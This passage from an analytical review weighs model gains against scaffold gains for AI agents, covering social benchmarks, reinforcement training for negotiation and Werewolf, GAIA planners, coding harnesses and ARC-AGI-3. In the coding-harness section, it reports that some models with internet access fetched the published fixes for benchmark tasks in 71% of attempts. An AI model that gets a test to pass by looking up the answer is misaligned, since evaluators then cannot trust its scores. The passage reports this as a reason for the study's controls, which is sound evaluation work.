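The 36% failure rate among highly rated conversations is an average across models whose individual rates range from 16.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 69.9% for Qwen3-8B. Comparing models by their ratings can therefore understate the differences between them. If a rating of 8 or more counted as success, GPT-4o would have succeeded in 84% of its tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 97%. That 12.5-point difference is less than half the difference in Verified Success.

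Ratings can also put models in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Luna has a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its Verified Success is 30 points lower. A judge has little reason to mark down a friendly conversation that ends in agreement, and may well miss that the agreed time suits only one speaker.

When researchers using goal ratings report a small gain from a better model, the real gain may be much bigger, but the same is true of gains from scaffolds. The 0.47 points that Tool-Mediated Interaction added to Qwen3.8-Flash's rating could reflect a large improvement in what the agent got done or almost none, because rating points can't be converted into successes. The compressed scale is a reason to distrust small differences from either source.

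### Could a scaffold have done as much?

Kang and colleagues ran all thirteen models in the same scaffold, so the large gain they found came from changing the model. But we can't tell from their comparison whether another scaffold would also have raised GPT-4o's score by 30 points.

Some of the failures look easy to fix. A filter could remove form text that leaks into the dialogue, and a second call to the model could check the form against the transcript before the agent submits it. In one conversation, two people give non-overlapping times for using a shared table, but Qwen3-8B says the times overlap and its partner accepts this. A few lines of ordinary code could catch that error.

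Other failures may be harder for a scaffold to fix. In a side experiment on 12 scenarios, Kang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B the private conditions before it talked to its partner, as a perfect information-gathering scaffold would. Feasibility rose from 60.4% to 72.9%, and Verified Success, scored by a different judge, rose from 31.3% to 39.6%. With only 48 tasks per condition, both increases could be due to chance. If they are roughly right, knowing everything about the other side raised Qwen3-8B's Verified Success by about 8 points, whereas Qwen3.8-27B scored 34 points higher than Qwen3-8B on the main test without that help.

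### Training social skill into the weights

The absorption argument also requires that training can teach a model what a scaffold would otherwise supply. In conversation, the main obstacle is working out which utterances deserve credit for the result. An agent may speak ten times before anyone knows whether the deal worked, and it may have started well but finished badly.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, borrowed a solution from game theory, the *Shapley value*, which divides a team's winnings among its members. They treat an agent's utterances as the team. To find out what a set of utterances is worth, they rebuild the conversation with only those utterances and the partner's replies to them, have models continue it to the end, and score the result. The credit for one utterance is then

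credit = average of (value with the utterance − value without it)

where the average runs over every order in which one could add the utterances. In their example with three utterances there are six orders. The second utterance adds 1.2 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 or 1.0 where it comes in the middle, and 0.6 in the two where it comes last. Its credit is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. A longer conversation has too many subsets to try them all, so the method samples up to 200 and simulates two continuations of each.

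A separate reward model learns to predict these credits and then guides the training of the agent, which has already been trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal rating on SOTOPIA-Hard from 5.90 to 7.18, with GPT-4o as partner and judge, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. Like SocialDreamer, the method simulates how a conversation might continue, but only during training.

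*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each utterance directly. After every turn, a reward model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, tact, and staying in character. It gives more weight to rapport early on and to the goal in the middle. In one test conversation, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without annoying him. The untrained model politely agreed with everything until Benjamin suggested a time limit himself, while the trained one proposed a timer and accepted Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds.

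These are the average goal scores on SOTOPIA-Hard against four different partners, with a DeepSeek model as judge:

| | Untrained | With SocialRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.55 | 5.99 | 1.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.82 | 6.67 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.68 | 7.07 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.72 | 6.89 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.99 | | |

The better a model was to begin with, the less the training added. And GPT-5.5, without any of it, beat all four trained models.

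Kang and colleagues used their paired worlds for training as well. After each of the agent's turns, they ask the model, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the talking stopped there. A program checks this tentative plan in both worlds. Until Maya says whether she can attend, Leo's plan is the same in both worlds and fits at most one. Once she has said so, the plans should come apart, each fitting its own world. The method tracks this with a running score:

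score = 0.25 × (own plan fits) + 0.10 × (own plan fits − other world's plan fits)

Each "fits" is 1 if the plan satisfies the conditions of the world the agent is in and 0 if it doesn't. The second part applies only once the agent has had access to the deciding fact in both conversations. Each turn gets credit for what it adds to the score, except the last, which gets the final reward minus the credit already assigned. If the score goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.35 and the final reward is 1, the three turns get 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. These add up to 1, so the method moves credit to earlier turns without changing the total.

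After 384 practice conversations with paired credit, Qwen3-8B's Verified Success rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. Standard reinforcement learning, with all the credit on the last turn, reached 25.0%, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than its standard error. Training probably helped, but it is unclear whether the paired credit did. Feasibility rose by only 3 points, so most of the improvement was in how well the conversations supported the plans. The trained model was still 22 points behind the next model in the table.

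### Werewolf, with prompts and with training

Training had a far larger effect in games with hidden roles. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models only for winning Werewolf, Avalon and four similar games. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. A player can reason perfectly and still lose because someone else votes badly, so a win or a loss is weak evidence of how that player played.

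The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. This player can win at the end by naming the player who is secretly Merlin. Most of the result depends on that guess, so win-or-lose rewards were enough for training. The trained Assassin began giving short, agreeable replies during the game and saved its effort for the guess.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded two skills directly. *Social reading* is working out each player's role, which the game software can check. *Social influence* is getting other players to act as the agent intends. In one test, the other players voted on a proposed team, heard the agent speak, and voted again. Training raised the share of decisions that went the way the agent intended by 11 to 21 points across five models.

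They also tested the same two skills as a scaffold, without training. One prompt makes the agent write down its beliefs about the hidden roles, and the other makes it state the effect it wants its words to have. Together, the prompts raised the villagers' win rate in Werewolf by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model. An agent that tries to swing votes can hurt its own side if it suspects the wrong player. The influence prompt alone lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, while both prompts together raised it to 34%.

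Training on both skills in full games raised the win rate far more than the prompts did, from about 25% to nearly 100% with six players and from about 10% to at least 95% with nine. The nine-player version also won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different opponent models.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training, because one trained model played all the villagers. Copies of the same model can settle on habits that work among themselves but would fail with unfamiliar players. Raters who didn't know which model had played gave the trained model's games an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, up from 1.43. This is a clear improvement, but much more modest than the gain in win rates.

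### A model gain or a third route?

Under the definitions used here, all the training results are model gains, since the weights changed. It is less clear whether they support the view that the base model decides social results. Sutton's argument favours general methods, but this training has many hand-built parts, and the designers now put their knowledge into the reward instead of the prompt. The six qualities in SocialRL come from theories of conversation, and Kang and colleagues had to write acceptance rules for their scenarios.

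A follower of Sutton would expect general training to overtake these methods as well, and the SocialRL scores partly support this. Qwen3-8B scored 6.68 without social training, while Qwen2.5-7B, from the previous generation, scored 5.99 with it. But general progress had made the newer model better at pushing for its goals, not more tactful. Its average effect on its relationship with the partner was only 0.02 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 1.81 for the older, trained model.

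Training and scaffolding can also depend on each other. The scaffold in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* has the model think about the situation and write a strategy, then write its reply in a second call that includes the strategy but not the thinking. The training rewards both steps. If several sampled replies clearly differ in how far they advance the goal, the reward depends on the goal. If they are about equal, it depends on how well the reply carries out the strategy. These are goal ratings for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as partner and judge:

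| | All of SOTOPIA | SOTOPIA-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold, no training | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Scaffold only | 6.74 | 5.91 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.13 | 6.74 |
| Scaffold and imitation of expert conversations | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Scaffold, imitation and reinforcement learning | 8.78 | 7.65 |

The scaffold added almost nothing until the model was trained to use it. It may have added a lot after that, but the last row also differs from the third row in its imitation stage and rewards, so the table doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

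It makes sense to treat this kind of training as a third option when deciding what to try next. A company that rents GPT-6 Astra usually can't retrain it this way, but it can rewrite the prompts immediately. A company that runs its own 8-billion-parameter model can do both, and the results above suggest it should consider training the model inside the scaffold it plans to use.

### Reasoning models and social scores

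Feng and colleagues found that models trained to reason did relatively poorly on social tasks, which is evidence against the idea that general progress brings social skill with it. On SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as the partner, five reasoning models, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 6.19 and 6.70, below both GPT-4o and the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues suggest that long deliberation may interfere with the intuitive responses that conversation needs.

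The gap looks wider when each model talks to a copy of itself, with the reasoning models scoring 5.14 to 5.86 against 7.93. But the untrained Qwen2.5-7B also beat every reasoning model in self-play, scoring 6.21, although it did worse than all of them when GPT-4o was the partner. Self-play scores evidently depend as much on the partner as on the agent. Perhaps two capable bargainers concede less to each other.

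The test conditions also favored the trained model. It had imitated GPT-4o's conversations, its rewards came from SOTOPIA's own scoring scheme, and GPT-4o was both its partner and its judge in the evaluation. The study's human raters compared it with another trained model, not with the reasoning models. In the SOTOPIA-π experiment, GPT-4 rated itself and that experiment's trained model almost equally, but human judges saw a larger gap.

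The ranking doesn't hold for newer models. Sotopia-RL, an earlier training method, scored about the same as o1 in the tests by Feng and colleagues (6.68 against 6.65). In the SocialRL tests, a model trained with Sotopia-RL averaged 5.09, while GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99. In HICO-Bench, GPT-6 Astra succeeds nearly three times as often as the trained Qwen3-8B. Neither the SocialRL nor the HICO-Bench comparison tests the same model with and without reasoning, so long deliberation may still do some harm that other improvements outweigh.

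The evidence still supports a weaker version of the finding, that social results don't rise in step with everything else. GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer than GPT-4o but scores only 0.8 points higher on HICO-Bench, because its plans are feasible more often but its conversations support them less often. In the Werewolf tests without special prompts, Qwen2.5-14B won 15% of its games, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B won 24%. The three most successful models in HICO-Bench also have slightly lower relationship ratings than all the others except Qwen3-8B.

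### New scaffolds for old

Defenders of scaffolding can accept that models learn to do what scaffolds once did for them, and reply that each such gain makes a new scaffold possible. Tool-Mediated Interaction, for example, probably works only because developers have trained models on long series of tool calls, which models once made only when a scaffold prompted them to.

The model may also absorb only part of the scaffold. The villagers that Zhang and colleagues trained still write out their beliefs about the hidden roles, even in tests against new opponents. The training taught the model to write out these beliefs well, but it didn't show that the model could do without this step.

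Some of what a scaffold provides can't be trained into the model's weights. An agent can't learn from general training whether a particular person is free tomorrow. It has to ask them or check their calendar, and the scaffold determines whether it has access to the calendar. A better model will be better at asking, but permission to read the calendar is useful to any model.

This reply supports scaffolding in general more than any particular scaffold. A team may spend three months on a planning module that the next model makes redundant, even if some other module would then be worth building. The reply could also be true even if each new scaffold brings a smaller gain than the one it replaces. Testing for that requires measuring the gains, and most of the existing measurements come from coding.

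## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

If stronger models can do for themselves what scaffolds do for weaker ones, the gain from any given scaffold should fall towards zero as models improve. The capability-threshold argument requires only that the scaffold add more than the next model upgrade would, so a shrinking gain would weaken the argument without refuting it. A gain that held up over several generations of models would be hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models do the scaffold's work themselves.

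In this section's tests, models look up answers, repair software, edit spreadsheets and play puzzle games. None of these tasks is social, since no outside party has to agree to anything. Most of the controlled comparisons use such tasks because they are easy to score.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the preregistered prediction that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each. GAIA's own scoring program marked the answers, with no judge model.

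There were three scaffolds, and within each one the same model played every role:

- *ReAct* is the standard agent loop, with no separate planning step.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* has the model write a short list of next steps, carry them out with tools, and then review the answer. If the review rejects the answer, the planner revises the list.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a complete plan without any tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

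The prediction roughly held at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 3 and 6 for the three frontier models. The prediction failed at Level 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding attempts that a software fault ended early.

| Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
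|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the largest difference in score between scaffolds, at 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 6 points, which could be chance. Starace concludes that the gap between scaffolds is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

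The rows are in order of ReAct score, and the best scaffold's gains over ReAct are 19, 22, 28, 17 and 6. The gain rises and then falls, as the planner's gain did in the earlier model of a task with k steps. Five models from three companies can't establish a curve, but the apparent trend depends on which of them are tested, since scaffold gains grow with capability across the Claude models and shrink across Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5.

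### How much of the 28 points is planning?

The three scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a browser that keeps its state between calls, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore measure the combined effect of tools and planning. At Level 2, ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two. Clicking through pages one at a time takes more calls than searching, so the browser probably explains part of that difference.

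The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the difference between them is the fairer measure of what the control loop contributes. At Level 2, that difference was 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. On this measure, Opus goes from the most scaffold-sensitive model in the experiment to the least, and Haiku, the weakest model, is the most sensitive, much as Starace had predicted. But both scaffolds include a planner, so this comparison can't show what a planner adds over having none.

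Haiku's 26 points do show how much a planner can lower a score. At Level 1, planner-then-executor roughly halved Haiku's score, from 46% with ReAct to 23%. The model had to write the whole plan before looking anything up, and then follow it. Planner-Actor-Rater, which let Haiku revise a plan that wasn't working, caused no similar drop. This fits the premise that a scaffold needs a competent model, though a weak model may cope with a plan it can revise.

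The software fault affected only the Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own software kit couldn't process, which ended 314 attempts early. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. The 28-point figure is accurate only if the lost attempts would have gone as well as the rest. They would probably have gone worse, because the fault occurred after the software had trimmed web addresses from a long conversation, and long conversations tend to come from hard questions.

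Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to control costs, although the registered plan was to leave it on. This applied to all five models, so the comparison between them is fair. But reasoning does some of what a planner does, so a planner probably adds less to Opus as people normally use it, with reasoning on.

Planner-then-executor did not do best on questions that came with documents such as spreadsheets and PDFs, though Starace had also expected it to, since the order of operations matters there. There were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of their Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

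### A threshold among the Claude models

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are three tiers from one developer, so their GAIA scores also let us compare the gain from a scaffold with the gain from moving up a tier. The threshold argument depends on this comparison, which Starace didn't make. The scaffold gain is the change in score from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater, and the model gain is the change from one tier to the next under ReAct, both in percentage points.

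| | Level 1 scaffold gain | Level 1 model gain | Level 2 scaffold gain | Level 2 model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 20.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.4 | | 27.9 | |

At Level 2, switching from Haiku to Sonnet would have helped slightly more than changing Haiku's scaffold, while changing Sonnet's scaffold would have helped far more than switching to Opus. The threshold argument predicts this pattern, which also holds if the faulty attempts count as failures. The scaffold gain is then 11.2 for Haiku and 9.7 for Sonnet. At Level 1 the pattern is absent, and moving up a tier helps more than changing the scaffold for both models.

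The 3.5-point gap between Sonnet and Opus on the harder questions looks suspiciously small, though. Opus led by 17 points on the easier questions with the same scaffold and tools, and there is no obvious reason for the gap to shrink unless something else was holding both models back. The browser is a likely candidate. If so, Sonnet and Opus improved because they had a better way to search the web, and we can't credit the planner with much of the gain.

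### The 45% ceiling on adding agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report a threshold in the opposite direction. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, a planning game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. In the first kind of team, the agents work separately and pool their results. In the second they talk to each other, in the third they report to an orchestrator, and in the fourth they do both. All configurations had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

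Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the drawbacks of coordination. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one record, while a team has to condense that record into messages, which lose information, and divide a fixed amount of text among several agents. A team's extra exploration can outweigh these drawbacks when a single agent fails most of the time, but when a single agent already does well, there is less left to gain and the drawbacks are the same.

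The effect varied widely by task. Compared with a single agent, a team with an orchestrator scored 81% higher on financial analysis, where the work splits into separate parts. On the planning game, where each step constrains the next, teams scored 39% to 70% lower. Unchecked mistakes were part of the problem. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams with no central check amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. The paper's statistical model, which includes the 45% ceiling, explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, so the ceiling is a rough guide.

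Here, one kind of architecture stops helping once the model is good enough, which seems to support the absorption view. The average score also kept rising with model capability under all five architectures.

But the 45% threshold refers to success on a particular task, not to a model's general competence, so the same model can be above it on one benchmark and below it on another. As models improve, they pass the threshold on existing tasks, and people then give them harder tasks on which they are below it again.

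Adding agents also differs from adding a planner. Kim and colleagues count a model as a single agent even if it reasons step by step, uses tools and reflects on its work, provided it does all this in one loop. By that definition, the planning module that Wang and colleagues tested would be part of a single agent. It adds a few sentences to the prompt, removes nothing from the record and uses little of the budget, so the problems that produce the 45% ceiling mostly don't apply to it.

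Planner-Actor-Rater falls in between, with three roles that share one record. Sonnet and Opus already scored above 45% on Level 2 of GAIA with ReAct. Sonnet still gained 10 points and Opus 14 with Planner-Actor-Rater, counting faulty attempts as failures. The shared record may have avoided coordination overhead, but the change of tools could again explain the gains instead.

The ceiling is even harder to apply to social tasks. Arranging a meeting among Ana, Ben and Chloe resembles the planning game, since each person's answer limits the options for the others. But these three people are part of the task, so a designer can't remove the overhead of communicating with them by using one agent instead of three.

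### Coding harnesses and the rerun test

Coding has the largest set of comparisons between complete scaffolds, or harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two are full products with long instructions and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

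The control was a rerun of the same model in the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did switching the harness. Switching the model changed 26%. If an evaluator ran each harness once and found a difference of a few tasks, that difference would mostly be due to chance.

The larger set, with 445 scored tasks, gives a better view of small differences. These are the percentages of tasks solved by the four models that ran on it, averaged over both runs for DeepSeek:

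| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 71.5 | 66.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 2.0 |

The last column covers only tasks that both harnesses completed, so it can differ slightly from the result of subtracting the scores shown. The Opus row uses 391 tasks. Liu and Han could bound eight of the twelve pairwise differences within 5 points in either direction. The average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about twenty times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions at every step.

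The two weaker models show the larger differences, as the absorption argument predicts. Opus 5.5 scored around 94%, which left little room for variation, but on the 45 hardest tasks, where there was more room, it still solved between 36 and 38 in every harness, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved between 20 and 27. Similarly, in earlier tests on Claude Opus 5, removing its file-editing tools, removing its command line, or using a year-old release of Claude Code changed its result by no more than one task out of 45.

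No harness made a weaker model outperform Opus 5.5. On the hardest tasks, Opus 5.5's worst result was nine tasks higher than the best result of any model outside the Opus line. When models were closer in ability, their ranking could depend on the harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 tasks in OpenCode, more than HY4-Preview solved in any harness. In mini-SWE-agent, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 20 or 21, while HY4-Preview solved 24 to 26.

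The largest loss was with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because of a limit on response length. Hitting this limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode doesn't. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

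Liu and Han also found that when they switched off reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks these numbers are noisy, but they are some evidence that a fuller harness can replace some of the model's own reasoning, which is a reason to be careful with the GAIA results.

The harness had a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, without a detectable improvement. With Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the harnesses' costs were within 8% of one another. The minimal harness isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step resends the whole history, the model used the most text in mini-SWE-agent, even though that harness has the shortest instructions.

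Smaller comparisons also found modest differences in success rates. The Belgian research institute imec ran two models in three harnesses on 64 coding tasks and found success rates between 44% and 53%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of at most 8 percentage points on two models, but a 40-fold difference in the amount of text used.

### Opposite effects that cancel

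A scaffold can have an effect even when the average gain is near zero. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with a neutral one, deepagents, on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. The two differences are each 1.25 points before rounding and in opposite directions, so they average to zero, but the uncertainty allows a real difference of several points either way.

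The average for Opus conceals two large effects. On 61 repairs to existing software, Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse than the neutral one. On 19 programming-contest problems, it did 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and says it needs a planned replication. The tasks also aren't typical, because they deliberately included all 24 on which the two companies' own agents had disagreed in an earlier screening. Still, the results from the simulated town were similar, with the planning module raising GPT-3.5's score on some of the five types of task and lowering it on others. A claim that scaffold gains have shrunk to nothing needs to hold within each type of task as well as on average.

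### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Unlike in the results above, the scaffold still makes a large difference to a frontier model's score on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another at its maximum reasoning effort.

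The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and works the same way for every company's models. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when the conversation grows too long (compaction). Neither harness gives the model a plan or hints about the games.

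| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The better harness was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the runs at maximum effort. From low effort upwards, the scaffold gain falls as the model reasons more, so extra reasoning makes up for some of what the Standard harness discards. This is expensive because the model has to work out the same things again on every move. In the Standard harness, low effort did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which that harness keeps.

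OpenAI had noticed the problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found a larger effect.

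The scaffold gain was 25.0 points for Sol and 35.9 for Astra, a much stronger model. This fits poorly with the idea that scaffold gains shrink with each generation, although the two figures come from different sets of games and aren't strictly comparable. Sol gained more in relative terms, because its score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by a little over half.

The model upgrade produced a larger gain than either. On the hidden games in the minimal harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. If a team using Sol in July had known what was coming, it would have gained more by waiting for Astra than by changing the settings. Once it had Astra, changing the harness added 36 points, and another model upgrade could have added at most 37, since scores stop at 100%. Testing the threshold would require running Astra's successor in the minimal harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists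 GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026, a score no scaffold could raise, but doesn't label the harness.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The minimal harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. This is close to the absorption view, and Astra's behavior partly supports it. In the minimal harness, Astra invented a shorthand for recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned, and these notes partly made up for the memory that the harness didn't provide.

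### Where the large gains come from

Task length alone doesn't explain why Astra gained 36 points from a change of harness while Opus 5.5 gained almost nothing, because hard coding tasks can also take more than a hundred steps. The three coding harnesses all keep a record of what the agent has done and give it the means to do the job, whereas ARC-AGI-3 compared a harness that keeps the model's reasoning with one that discards it. Two of the coding harnesses also condense a long history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't, and it ran out of context in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly on tasks that the other harnesses also failed.

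Making context scarce also produces large harness effects in coding, as this explanation predicts. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted coding agents to a window of 20,480 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), far less than current models can read. One version of the harness supplied the conversation in full and in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same settings also helped three other models with different designs.

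Missing tools and faulty connections have similar effects. The browser may account for much of the 28-point gap on GAIA, and even a better model can't read a page it has no means of opening. A length limit probably accounts for OpenCode's trouble with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which one coding harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

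Room for improvement matters too, but it doesn't distinguish the two groups. Astra had 37 points left to gain in the minimal harness, and the better harness added nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had about 17 points left to gain on the larger coding set, but no harness changed its score by more than 2 points. Gains seem to depend more on what the harness leaves out than on how much room is left.

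A scaffold that restores lost information or access should keep its value longer than one that prompts the model to do something it could do unprompted. A planning module is mostly the second kind, since it gives the model no new facts or tools. GPT-5.5's GAIA scores are consistent with this, since it gained at most 6 points from planning and better search tools combined.

Most social tests are too short to show the effect of lost context, since everything the characters say in a SOTOPIA episode fits easily into the prompt. Keeping Qwen's earlier reasoning accounted for little of the gain Chen and colleagues found. The rules a model works out in a puzzle game may exist only in its reasoning, but the offers in a negotiation are already in the transcript.

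Organising an event over several days is more like ARC-AGI-3, because the agent has to remember who accepted, who was unsure and why, long after those conversations have left the prompt. Goel and Zhu came closest to testing this, and their summaries of past episodes weren't enough in the scenes where earlier events mattered. Nobody has repeated that test with a model of Astra's generation, trained to carry its own notes and reasoning across long tasks.

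## How credit is divided between model and scaffold

Researchers have estimated how much of an agent's performance comes from its model and how much from its scaffold. Their estimates differ widely, sometimes on data from the same leaderboard. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they compared and how they measured each one's contribution. The data cover coding, science, web browsing, general assistance and customer service, and only customer service is a social task.

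### What a share of variance measures

The usual method treats an agent's score as a sum:

score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The model effect is how far a model scores above or below the average across scaffolds, and the scaffold effect is how far a scaffold scores above or below the average across models. The pair effect is whatever remains. It may arise because a scaffold suits one company's models, but in practice it also includes random differences between runs. If every pair effect is zero, a scaffold adds the same number of points to every model.

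Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The model's share is the variance of the model effects divided by the sum of the three variances. It describes the spread of scores in one collection of agents, so it changes when the collection does. These scores are invented:

| Model | Plain scaffold | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 90 |

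Suppose a researcher tests only B and C. The model effects are −5 and +5, and so are the scaffold effects. Both have a variance of 25, so the model and scaffold each get 50% of the credit. With all four models, the model effects are −25, −5, +5 and +25, and their variance is 325. The model's share is now 325/350, or 93%, although the planner still adds 10 points to every model.

Squaring also magnifies differences. If model effects are three times as large as scaffold effects, the model gets nine times the credit.

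A developer can't tell from a large model share what to change next. Someone using model B gains 10 points from adding the planner and 10 from switching to model C, whichever sample the researcher chose. The capability-threshold argument could be right even if models get nearly all the credit and every pair effect is zero. If the strongest available models are two points apart, a planner that adds 10 points to each improves scores more than upgrading from one to the next.

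### One coding leaderboard, several answers

Bulut fitted a version of this sum to 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, adding a term for the difficulty of each task. He measured ability in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of solving a task. Across all the runs, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the particular pairing of the two for 9%.

The 38% is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. When a scaffold and a model appear only together, the data can't separate their effects, and the split depends largely on the assumptions of the statistical method. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. The model's share rose to 81%, and the scaffold's fell to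 14%.

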